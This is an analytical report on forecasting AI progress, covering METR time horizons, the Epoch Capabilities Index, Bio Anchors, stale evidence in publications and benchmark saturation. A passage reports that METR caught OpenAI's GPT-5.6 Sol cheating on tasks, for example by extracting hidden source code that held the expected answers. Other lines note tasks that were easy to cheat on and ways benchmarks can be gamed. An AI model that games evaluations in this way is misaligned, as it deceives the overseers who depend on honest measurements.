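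The other reason was how well AI did on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's, and now thought they were about 20 times as long. Because these tasks are easy to check, a company can train a model on them, and the model can then write its own tests and keep correcting its work until it passes. Greenblatt's agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work on large software projects, though the code was of low quality.

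Greenblatt thought that AI's judgement was improving much more slowly. METR's November tests included tasks that need judgement, such as designing a new evaluation of AI. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Judgement is improving, but nobody has enough data to calculate a doubling time for it.

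Time horizons could also start growing faster because long tasks are easier to divide than short ones. Cotra points out that several people can usefully share a month-long software project but not an hour of debugging. A very long project may be mostly a set of shorter tasks, just as a hundred-question arithmetic test is a hundred very short tasks. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months.

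If this made each doubling easier than the one before, growth would be faster than exponential. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time. All the doublings together then take

$$4 + 4(0.9) + 4(0.9)^2 + \dots = \frac{4}{1-0.9} = 40 \text{ months}$$

After 40 months, the formula gives an infinite time horizon. This means only that an AI could keep working on a project of any length, not that it would be infinitely capable. A forecaster who assumed that the time horizon would keep doubling every four months would expect ten doublings in that time, or about a thousandfold increase.

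A total can also grow faster without any of its parts speeding up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing at a fairly steady three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic at about tenfold. The total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it. If one company earns $90 million and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another earns $10 million and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. The best score on a benchmark can start rising faster in the same way, when a company that improves quickly overtakes one that improves slowly.

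### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks are poor material for long trends because they are useful for only a year or two. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by joining many of them together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which uses the same S-shaped function as METR's time horizon:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

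$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores connect the benchmarks they were tested on. Ho and colleagues estimated all the values together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

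The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, on a scale where GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Ho and colleagues then tested how well a straight line through the data available in September 2024 would have predicted the following year. The forecast was slightly too low and missed the effect of reasoning models, which set every new record after October 2024.

Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the whole record and found that the pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. A forecaster who extended the earlier pace from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 1.81 in June 2024 would have predicted about 2.2 for August 2025, roughly the level of OpenAI's first reasoning models, but GPT-5 reached 2.65 that month. By Ho and colleagues' rough conversion, that gap amounts to a fivefold difference in time horizon.

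Ho and colleagues date the acceleration to April 2024, several months before the first reasoning model, so either something else had already sped up progress or the date is imprecise. It may also be a false alarm, because their method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on artificial data that had none. But METR's time horizons also started growing faster in 2024, which makes a false alarm less likely.

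More recent scores don't show another jump of that size. Epoch AI scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Lee reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The best public models gained about 20 points in the 14 months before GPT-5 and 16 points in the 13 months after it. Comparing three models is crude, but if the pace had doubled, GPT-6 Astra would have scored closer to 190.

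### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public scores leave out the models that companies use internally. Between August and October 2026, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures.

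The main public evidence of faster progress comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

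METR guessed that AI's help with research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but it was very unsure and thought other factors had contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The cause matters a lot for forecasts because progress may return to its old pace after a one-time gain from a single large purchase of computing power, but may keep accelerating if better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI.

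Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Some of the removed evidence was also open to more than one interpretation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the case for a lasting speed-up depends on the unreleased models. The public models alone could still fit a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model with no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised, since Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

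News coverage made the finding sound broader than it was. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which had already sped up most in Epoch AI's analysis.

The doubled pace of Anthropic's index also doesn't quite match METR's time horizons. If time horizons had sped up as much, their doubling time would have fallen from about four months to about two. The reported figure is 3.6 months. Both results could be right, because the time horizons cover public models from several companies, and a doubling time calculated over a long period would partly hide a recent change. But a forecaster who applied Anthropic's doubled pace to METR's chart would expect time horizons to grow 64-fold in a year,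 compared with tenfold at the reported pace.

### Forecasts built on inputs

Some forecasters extend the trend in the resources used to build AI instead of the trend in test scores. The best-known example is Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews. Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train an AI with human-level abilities, so the report averaged several guesses, which it called anchors. One was based on the computing power of the human brain, and another on all the computation in animals' brains over the course of evolution. Cotra then estimated how fast the available computation was growing and calculated when it would reach the required amount.

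The growth that matters is in effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra's median date was 2053. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model that allowed AI to speed up AI research, and the median moved to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared both models' assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements.

| Yearly growth | Assumed | Measured |
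|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra and Davidson's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close, so they largely foresaw the boom in data centres. They did not account for companies training each model for longer. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the gap between their forecasts and what happened comes from algorithms.

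If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it takes 1.8 years to grow tenfold. At 10.7-fold a year, it takes just under one year. If AGI needs a trillion times as much effective compute as the best model of 2020 had, effective compute would reach that level in about 2042 at the slower pace and about 2032 at the faster one. The full models are more complicated, but when Crox put the measured growth into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved to 2030.

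Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from one study of image recognition, which measured how much computation later programs needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012. That amount had halved every 16 months, so efficiency had grown about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower growth for human-level AI, because researchers couldn't work directly on a goal that nobody had reached. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part of the model that had received the least work.

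Many critics attacked the biological guesses instead, which turned out to matter less. According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest guesses cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist briefly pointed to the thin evidence on algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, argued that Cotra should have used ranges rather than single numbers for important growth rates. Ranges would have raised the probability of early dates in the model, which gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

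The measured growth rates are also uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated from the Epoch index that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, but their results ranged from no improvement to 50-fold. The comparison shows that some of the assumptions behind the 2053 date for AGI were wrong, but it doesn't prove that the date itself is wrong. The 2030 date depends on the same guesses about how much computation AGI needs, and on growth continuing at its recent pace.

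### The case that progress is levelling off

Fast growth can also end. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's data fit a curve that levels off at least as well as an exponential. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from 19 November 2025:

$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 t + \delta_2)$$

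Here $t$ is the release date, $\gamma$ is the ceiling, and the other two parameters set the steepness and timing. The curve grows almost exponentially at first. It then passes an inflection point, where growth in hours is fastest, and flattens out. Ge and colleagues put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

Their S-curve matched the data much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, but they acknowledge that this comparison favours the S-curve. They chose the curve that minimised errors in the time horizons themselves, so the newest models, which have the longest time horizons, counted most. METR minimised errors in the logarithms of the time horizons, so an error of a factor of two counted equally for old and new models.

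Later data clearly contradict this curve. This type of S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Kwa and colleagues put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, at about 110 minutes, and GPT-5 had a time horizon of 137 minutes that August. The inflection point lies between those dates, so the ceiling should be roughly four hours and not much more than four and a half. Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the curve's data, had a time horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and the bottom of its error range was above five.

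Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which the time horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for reasoning. When the first curve flattens, the second can still be rising steeply, so the product may look like one long exponential. They proved that a product of several evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing in this way until the last one passes its inflection point. In their view, the exponential trend depends on a new breakthrough arriving each time the gains from the last one run out.

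A two-curve model estimated that basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then fell below it. The reasoning curve can at most double after its inflection point. At the long-run pace, Opus 4.5's time horizon of five hours would have grown to about ten by July, so the model suggests a ceiling of around 20 hours, or somewhat more if basic ability was still improving. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon in September was a working week, about twice that ceiling.

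This evidence is weaker than the evidence against the single curve, because METR estimated most of the human times in its new suite, and an error of a factor of two is possible. A good measurement from early summer would have helped, but METR couldn't get one when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because the estimated time horizon depended heavily on how it counted Sol's attempts to cheat. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

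No amount of this kind of data can rule out a later plateau. METR points out that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible and wanted mainly to show how fragile such forecasts are. Their curves failed, but their argument about breakthroughs still holds, because reasoning models did speed up progress and nobody can predict the date of the next such advance from a trend line.

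Whether progress looks exponential also depends on the measure. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no scale of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does. The Epoch index and the time horizon describe many of the same models, but the index rises by roughly equal steps each year while the time horizon multiplies. A score out of 100 has to level off eventually, however much the models improve.

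Whether a forecast looks too fast or too slow can depend on the measure used. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. Naam calculated that the 80% time horizons in the original scenario were more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google had reported for real work inside their companies. OpenAI's internal time horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implied. But when Mowshowitz compared the scenario with METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, he found that progress was several months ahead of the scenario.

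## Forecasts that start from old information

A forecaster can have the right growth rate and still get the date wrong, because the starting figure is older than it looks. Cotra's January forecast left out more than a month of growth in this way. If a quantity doubles every $d$ months and a forecaster treats a figure from $L$ months ago as current, the true starting value is higher by a factor of

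$$2^{L/d}$$

and every date calculated from the old figure comes out $L$ months late. At the 3.6-month doubling time reported for time horizons in November, the factor is 1.2 after one month and 10 after a year. A forecaster who knows the age of a figure can add the missing growth, so old data do most harm when they carry no date.

### From training to citation

The delay begins inside the AI companies, where staff usually work with a new model before outsiders can test it. In early 2026, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog guessed that the public was getting the best coding models about a month after the companies' own staff. *AI 2027* had led this reader to expect a gap of at least four months, and one of the project's forecasters agreed that the gap had become very small. The reader based the guess on little more than the ten weeks between the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. At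 the November doubling time, the best internal time horizon would be 1.2 times the best public one if the gap were one month, and 2.2 times if it were four.

This matters less for forecasts of public benchmark records, because an unreleased model usually can't set one, though insiders may know that a record is about to be broken. But a forecast of when AI will speed up research inside the companies depends directly on models that outsiders can't test. METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on internal data, much of which isn't public.

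Researchers need time to test a new model, write up the results and publish them. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models and calculated how old the newest model in each publication was on its publication date.

| Year of publication | Median age of the newest model tested | Share whose newest model already had a successor |
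|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 days | 69% |
| 2024 | 482 days | 90% |
| 2025 | 557 days | 92% |
| 2026 (to 28 November) | 531 days | 97% |

Some of the increase was unavoidable, because there were few old chatbots to test in 2023. In the 545 journal articles with usable dates, the median model was already 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days. Even instant peer review would remove only about a third of the delay. The models tested in preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review, had a median age of 218 days.

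In medicine, the most careful studies test some of the oldest models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the average lag between a model's release and a study of it grew from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. The median randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old, compared with three months for the median preprint.

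Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag more to the choice of model than to the length of the trials. They found that 62% of the randomised trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other research. But that comparison included only 22 trials, and it may understate the effect of slow research. A two-year trial that began in 2023 with GPT-3.5 would count as a study of a discontinued model, even though the model was current when the trial began.

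Forecasters then cite the published result, often without knowing how old it is. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. Only 18% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the tests. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested, so a forecaster who reads only the abstract may be unable to work out $L$.

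### Weaker models and settings

Many studies don't use the best model available even when they run their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the best model in each paper with the best public model at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. The median gap was 10.45 points. At the rate the best public models have improved since GPT-5, that is eight or nine months of progress, and the delay before publication adds to it.

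The size of this gap is uncertain. For papers that gave no test date, the audit used an assumed date of 180 days before publication. Other assumptions gave median gaps from 3.8 to 14.8 points. The 746 papers with known dates and scores had a median gap of 3.5 points, or about three months of progress, but researchers who report their dates may also choose models more carefully.

Some researchers test a cheaper version, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o is available. Others turn off a model's reasoning or give it no tools. Only 21% of the full papers on models with a reasoning mode stated whether it was on.

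Several such choices together can hide most of a model's ability. In an illustrative calculation, Gringras and Salahshoor started with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and applied nine downgrades, including weaker reasoning, a cheaper model and fewer tools. Multiplying the estimated losses reduced the score to 9.9%. The exact figure isn't reliable, because six of the nine losses are rough estimates and the other three come from comparisons that also changed the model. But even nine losses of 10% each, compounded, would leave only 39% of the original score.

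### The AI Digest baselines

Forecasters often take their starting figures from whoever asks the question. The AI Digest survey about 2025 listed recent results beside its questions, and some of these results went out of date while people were still answering. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). In December, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to 71.7%. According to Epoch AI, the survey did not update its reference figures until several weeks after it opened.

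The median FrontierMath forecast was 40%, and the final score was 40.7%. That forecast implied a gain of 38 points in about a year for a respondent who started from 2%, but only 16 points for one who started from 24%. More than half of the total gain came from o3, before 2025 began. A respondent who answered 40% in early December therefore predicted a much larger change than one who gave the same answer in January, although both forecasts are graded as equally accurate.

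A newer baseline doesn't guarantee a better forecast. Some respondents were reasoning from the old SWE-bench figure of 55%, which should have lowered their forecasts, but the median forecast was still too high. The median respondent expected a gain of 16 points over o3's score, and the actual gain was 9.

The old baseline caused larger errors in the revenue forecasts. The survey gave the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI figure was from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the combined rate was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 ($5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic). Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. The table applies different growth rates to each baseline and shows how much of the gap between the forecasts and the actual result of $30.4 billion the correct baseline would have closed.

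| Growth over the year | From $4.7 billion | From $6.4 billion | Share of the error due to the old base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $9.4 billion | $12.8 billion | 16% |
| 3-fold | $14.1 billion | $19.2 billion | 31% |
| 3.4-fold (implied by the median forecast) | $16.0 billion | $21.8 billion | 40% |
| 4.75-fold (actual) | $22.3 billion | $30.4 billion | All of it |

Even from the correct base, a forecast of threefold growth would have been more than $11 billion too low. The median forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. The old base accounts for a factor of 1.36 and the underestimate of growth for 1.40, so the two mistakes were about equally large.

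Respondents could have corrected most of the first mistake. If all $4.7 billion had dated from August, growth of two- to threefold a year would have raised it to $5.9–6.8 billion by December. The correct figure is in the middle of that range.

### METR's trials with software developers

An experiment from early 2025 still shapes estimates of how much AI helps programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose which tasks each developer could use AI for, then compared how long the tasks took with and without it. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

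Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would cut the time by almost 40%.

The trial tested AI under unusually difficult conditions. The developers knew their projects very well, the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions were accepted. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might well speed up the same people on the same work. By the time the paper appeared in July 2025, Anthropic had released Claude 4.

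The result also showed that missing information can make a forecast of AI progress too fast. *AI 2027* came out before METR published the trial, and its forecasters later decided that they had overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025. They wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that AI help did not reach the level they had estimated until late 2025.

METR began a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero effect, ranging from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown for the returning developers and from a 15% saving to a 9% slowdown for the new ones.

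METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because the study missed the people and tasks that benefited most. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

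Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without AI but two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the study finds no saving.

Some developers' recorded times were also unreliable because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR estimated an overall speed-up of about 6%, but called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any improvement. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), got 20% under assumptions chosen to favour large gains.

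People who cite these studies have made mistakes in both directions. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review from August, describes the later estimate for the original developers as "essentially unchanged", although it had moved from a 19% slowdown to an 18% saving. In April, *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) criticised posts that presented the second study as proof of an 18% saving. The blog post *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, updated in October 2026, still features the early-2025 slowdown prominently, but also mentions that METR's later estimates were unreliable. People still cite the first trial, despite its outdated tools, partly because nobody has repeated it as cleanly with new ones.

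Surveys are more recent but depend on people's impressions. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the value of their work. The median answers were a factor of 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and an expected 2.5 for March 2027. METR doubts that the gains are this large, partly because developers in its first trial overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points. It also notes that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later. Improvements in AI may therefore explain some of the difference between the optimistic surveys and the disappointing experiments.

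### Old findings that still hold

An old result may still hold for new models. Gringras and Salahshoor expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further behind the best available than papers with positive conclusions did, but found no clear difference. This is some evidence against the idea that most reported failures come from outdated models, though not strong evidence, because they didn't repeat any of the tests on newer models.

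*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) lists invented facts, sensitivity to the wording of a question and unreliable answers among the weaknesses that have lasted through several generations of models. However, a weakness can persist while becoming much less common. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, cites OpenAI's report that GPT-5 made about 45% fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on questions like those its users ask. Language models still invent facts, but an error rate measured on GPT-4o is no longer a good estimate for its successors.

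Iacono suggests judging how quickly a result will age by what it depends on. Scores, rankings and statements that AI can't do something are likely to age fastest. Patterns of error may last longer, and findings about people often last longest. In METR's first trial, for example, the 19% slowdown depended on the tools of early 2025, but the finding that developers misjudge how much time AI saves them may remain true with better tools.

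The best way to check whether a weakness remains is to test newer models. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes an automated method that groups similar failures from several generations of models. A weakness has probably gone if only older models appear in its group, and has persisted if newer ones appear too. The failures of more advanced models were increasingly confined to specialised scientific topics.

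A full repeat is often too expensive, so Iacono recommends retesting a small set of cases, such as important failures and tasks near the limit of the old model's ability. If an old model failed 40 questions and a new one still fails 35 of them, the weakness has probably persisted. If the new model fails only three, the old conclusion needs replacing. Researchers should also rerun the old model where they can, because a model with inconsistent answers will get some of its earlier failures right by chance. Only three of the 40 studies Iacono audited had clearly repeated any of their tests with a newer model.

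## How benchmarks stop measuring progress

Testing newer models on the same benchmark shows progress only while it has questions they might still fail. Once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that models score near the maximum, a forecaster can't tell from the scores whether newer models are still improving.

### Differences near the maximum score

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions. Model A gets 2% of questions of this kind wrong and model B gets 1% wrong. B makes half as many mistakes, which matters a lot to anyone who wants to leave it working unsupervised. On the benchmark, A should make about ten mistakes and B about five, but both numbers depend partly on which questions happen to be in the test. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

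$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.01 \times 0.99}{500}} \approx 0.0077$$

or 0.77 percentage points. The expected gap is one point, so a 95% confidence interval around it runs from about −0.5 to 2.5 points and includes zero. About one time in eight, A would score at least as well as B. A test would need roughly 2,300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Halving the errors is much easier to see in the middle of the scale. If one model gets 60% of the questions wrong and another gets 30% wrong, the gap is 30 points and the standard error is only 3 points.

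Both models answer the same questions, so an analyst can reduce the noise by comparing them question by question, but this may still not be enough to show that B is better. In the clearest case, B correctly answers every question that A does and five more. If the models were equally good, each of those five would be like a coin toss, and five tosses all land the same way one time in 16.

The newsletter Understanding AI points out that leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU since 2024, and suggests that the differences could be random noise. But the choice of questions can't explain a gap of several points, because MMLU has about 16,000 questions and the standard error of a difference between two models is only about 0.3 points. Differences in how people ran the test may explain some of the gap, and faulty questions may explain why no model scores much above 90%.

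### Faulty questions and leaked answers

If 6% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 94%, and one that answers 99% correctly scores about 93%. Someone who doesn't know about the wrong answers might conclude that the second model fails 7% of the questions, when it fails only 1%. A forecast of when a model will score 99% would never come true.

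Practical tasks can be faulty too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which announced January's larger task suite, reports that METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and rewrote the definitions of 40 others. Most of these tasks had confusing instructions, scoring errors, or an easy way for a model to cheat. Faults matter most when a forecast requires high reliability. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths. If 2% of those tasks were impossible, no model could reach 99% at any length.

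Leaked answers raise scores instead. If a share $c$ of the questions and answers was in a model's training data, and the model would otherwise answer a share $a$ correctly, its score is about

$$c + (1-c)a$$

If 20% of a benchmark's questions leak into the training data, a model that would otherwise score 70% scores 76% if it answers all the leaked questions correctly. Newer models are more likely to have trained on the leaked material, so a leak makes progress look faster than it is. Faulty questions can help reveal a leak, because a model that often gives the same wrong answers as the official answer key has probably seen them.

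A company can also inflate a score without seeing any answers. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had only about 14 tasks in one important range, those that take people a few hours. Most were cybersecurity competitions or machine-learning work, and descriptions of the tasks are public. A company could buy or generate many similar tasks and train on them. The post shows that this would be easy but does not show that any company did it. The training might make a model better at cybersecurity competitions, but the time horizon would then overstate its progress on other software work.

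### Why time-horizon estimates get less precise

When a model approaches 100% on an ordinary benchmark, the confidence interval around its score narrows because the score has little room to rise. A time horizon has no maximum, so its confidence interval widens as the model comes close to passing every task. Cotra considers this an advantage, because people should be less certain about a model's ability when they have no tasks that are too hard for it.

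METR's S-shaped curve shows how this happens. Solving its formula for the time horizon gives

$$h = t\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p$ is the success rate on tasks of length $t$. The table uses a $\beta$ of 0.6, about the value for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Success rate on 12-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 60% | 24 hours |
| 70% | 49 hours |
| 80% | 121 hours |
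| 90% | 467 hours |

If a suite has 20 tasks of this length, two more successes are enough to move down one row. METR fits its curve to tasks of every length and also estimates $\beta$, so its figures don't jump in exactly this way. But a few long tasks still have a very large effect on the result.

The interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 depended on very few long tasks. According to Cotra, the suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them in all six attempts, solved another ten at least once, and never solved the other five. Only five of the 19 had measured human times. METR counts 31 long tasks, but it includes those of exactly eight hours, which probably explains the difference.

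The larger suite had improved precision for only a few weeks. For Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but for Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, the top was 5.5 times the estimate.

Random errors in the human times are a smaller problem than the shortage of hard tasks. ErnestScribbler found that including these errors widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. Systematic errors are more worrying. Accounting for failed human attempts raised time horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could also be wrong, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

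METR's data are so uncertain that they fit very different forecasts. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that four growth curves matched the existing data equally well. If growth is exponential, there is a 95% probability that the time horizon reaches 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033. On one of the faster-than-exponential curves, the 95% range is July 2028 to March 2032.

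### METR's search for harder tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new suite as "nearly saturated". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so METR considers results above that length unreliable.

In June, METR (2026) tried only to find an upper limit on the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and Mythos 5 solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before. METR couldn't set a limit from these results. It concluded, partly from information provided by Anthropic, that Mythos 5 was probably in line with the existing trend. It also thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 had made poor choices about which measures of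 success to pursue.

According to Newsroom America, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, one of the judgement tasks in the November suite by Kinniment and colleagues. Models have room to improve on tasks like this, but a program can't simply check their answers.

METR has also piloted a different kind of measurement, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly gave researchers either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This test has no fixed maximum score, and participants can't choose tasks that suit one model. But the speed-up was measured on a single task and could be very different on another.

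### Are very long tasks really single tasks?

Adding longer tasks may not solve the problem if, as Cotra suspects, most very long projects are sets of shorter tasks. METR tries to choose tasks that people can't easily split up. Cotra's colleague Tom Cunningham gave an example of a task that is easy to split, which is counting the mentions of horses in *Anna Karenina*. One person might need ten hours, but 300 people could take a page each and finish in about a minute. A mathematician's year of work on one hard conjecture, however, might be a single long task.

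An AI's success on a project depends on whether the work can be divided and checked, as well as on its length. Suppose a 100-hour project consists of 20 separate five-hour parts, and an AI gets each part right 90% of the time. It completes the project only 12% of the time. If it can recognise the failed parts and retry each one once, it succeeds 82% of the time. A 100-hour project with parts that are easy to check may therefore be much easier than a 20-hour task that can't be divided.

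Cunningham proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would take to complete it. This would hardly change METR's existing results, because a team would need about as long as one person for tasks of up to about 20 hours. For longer projects, the two measures could differ greatly. The 100-hour project, for example, would count as roughly a five-hour task. METR has already struggled to time individuals on long tasks, and timing whole teams would cost even more.

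### What a score depends on

People often quote a benchmark score as if it were a property of the model. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, treats it as the result of a model, a test and a procedure together. In slightly simplified notation,

$$Y = f_{b,v}(\theta_m;\, p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the ability of model $m$, $b$ is the benchmark and $v$ is its version. The procedure consists of the prompts and harness $p$, the compute budget $r$, and the judge or scoring method $j$. The last term is random error. A change in any of these other than the model can change the score.

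In January, METR changed both its tasks and its harness. It ran five models on the original tasks in both harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes in the old harness to 164 in the new one, while OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. The confidence intervals overlap widely, but o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better in the old harness. METR also tested three models on the new tasks in both harnesses and found almost no difference. Most of the January revisions therefore came from the change of tasks and from chance.

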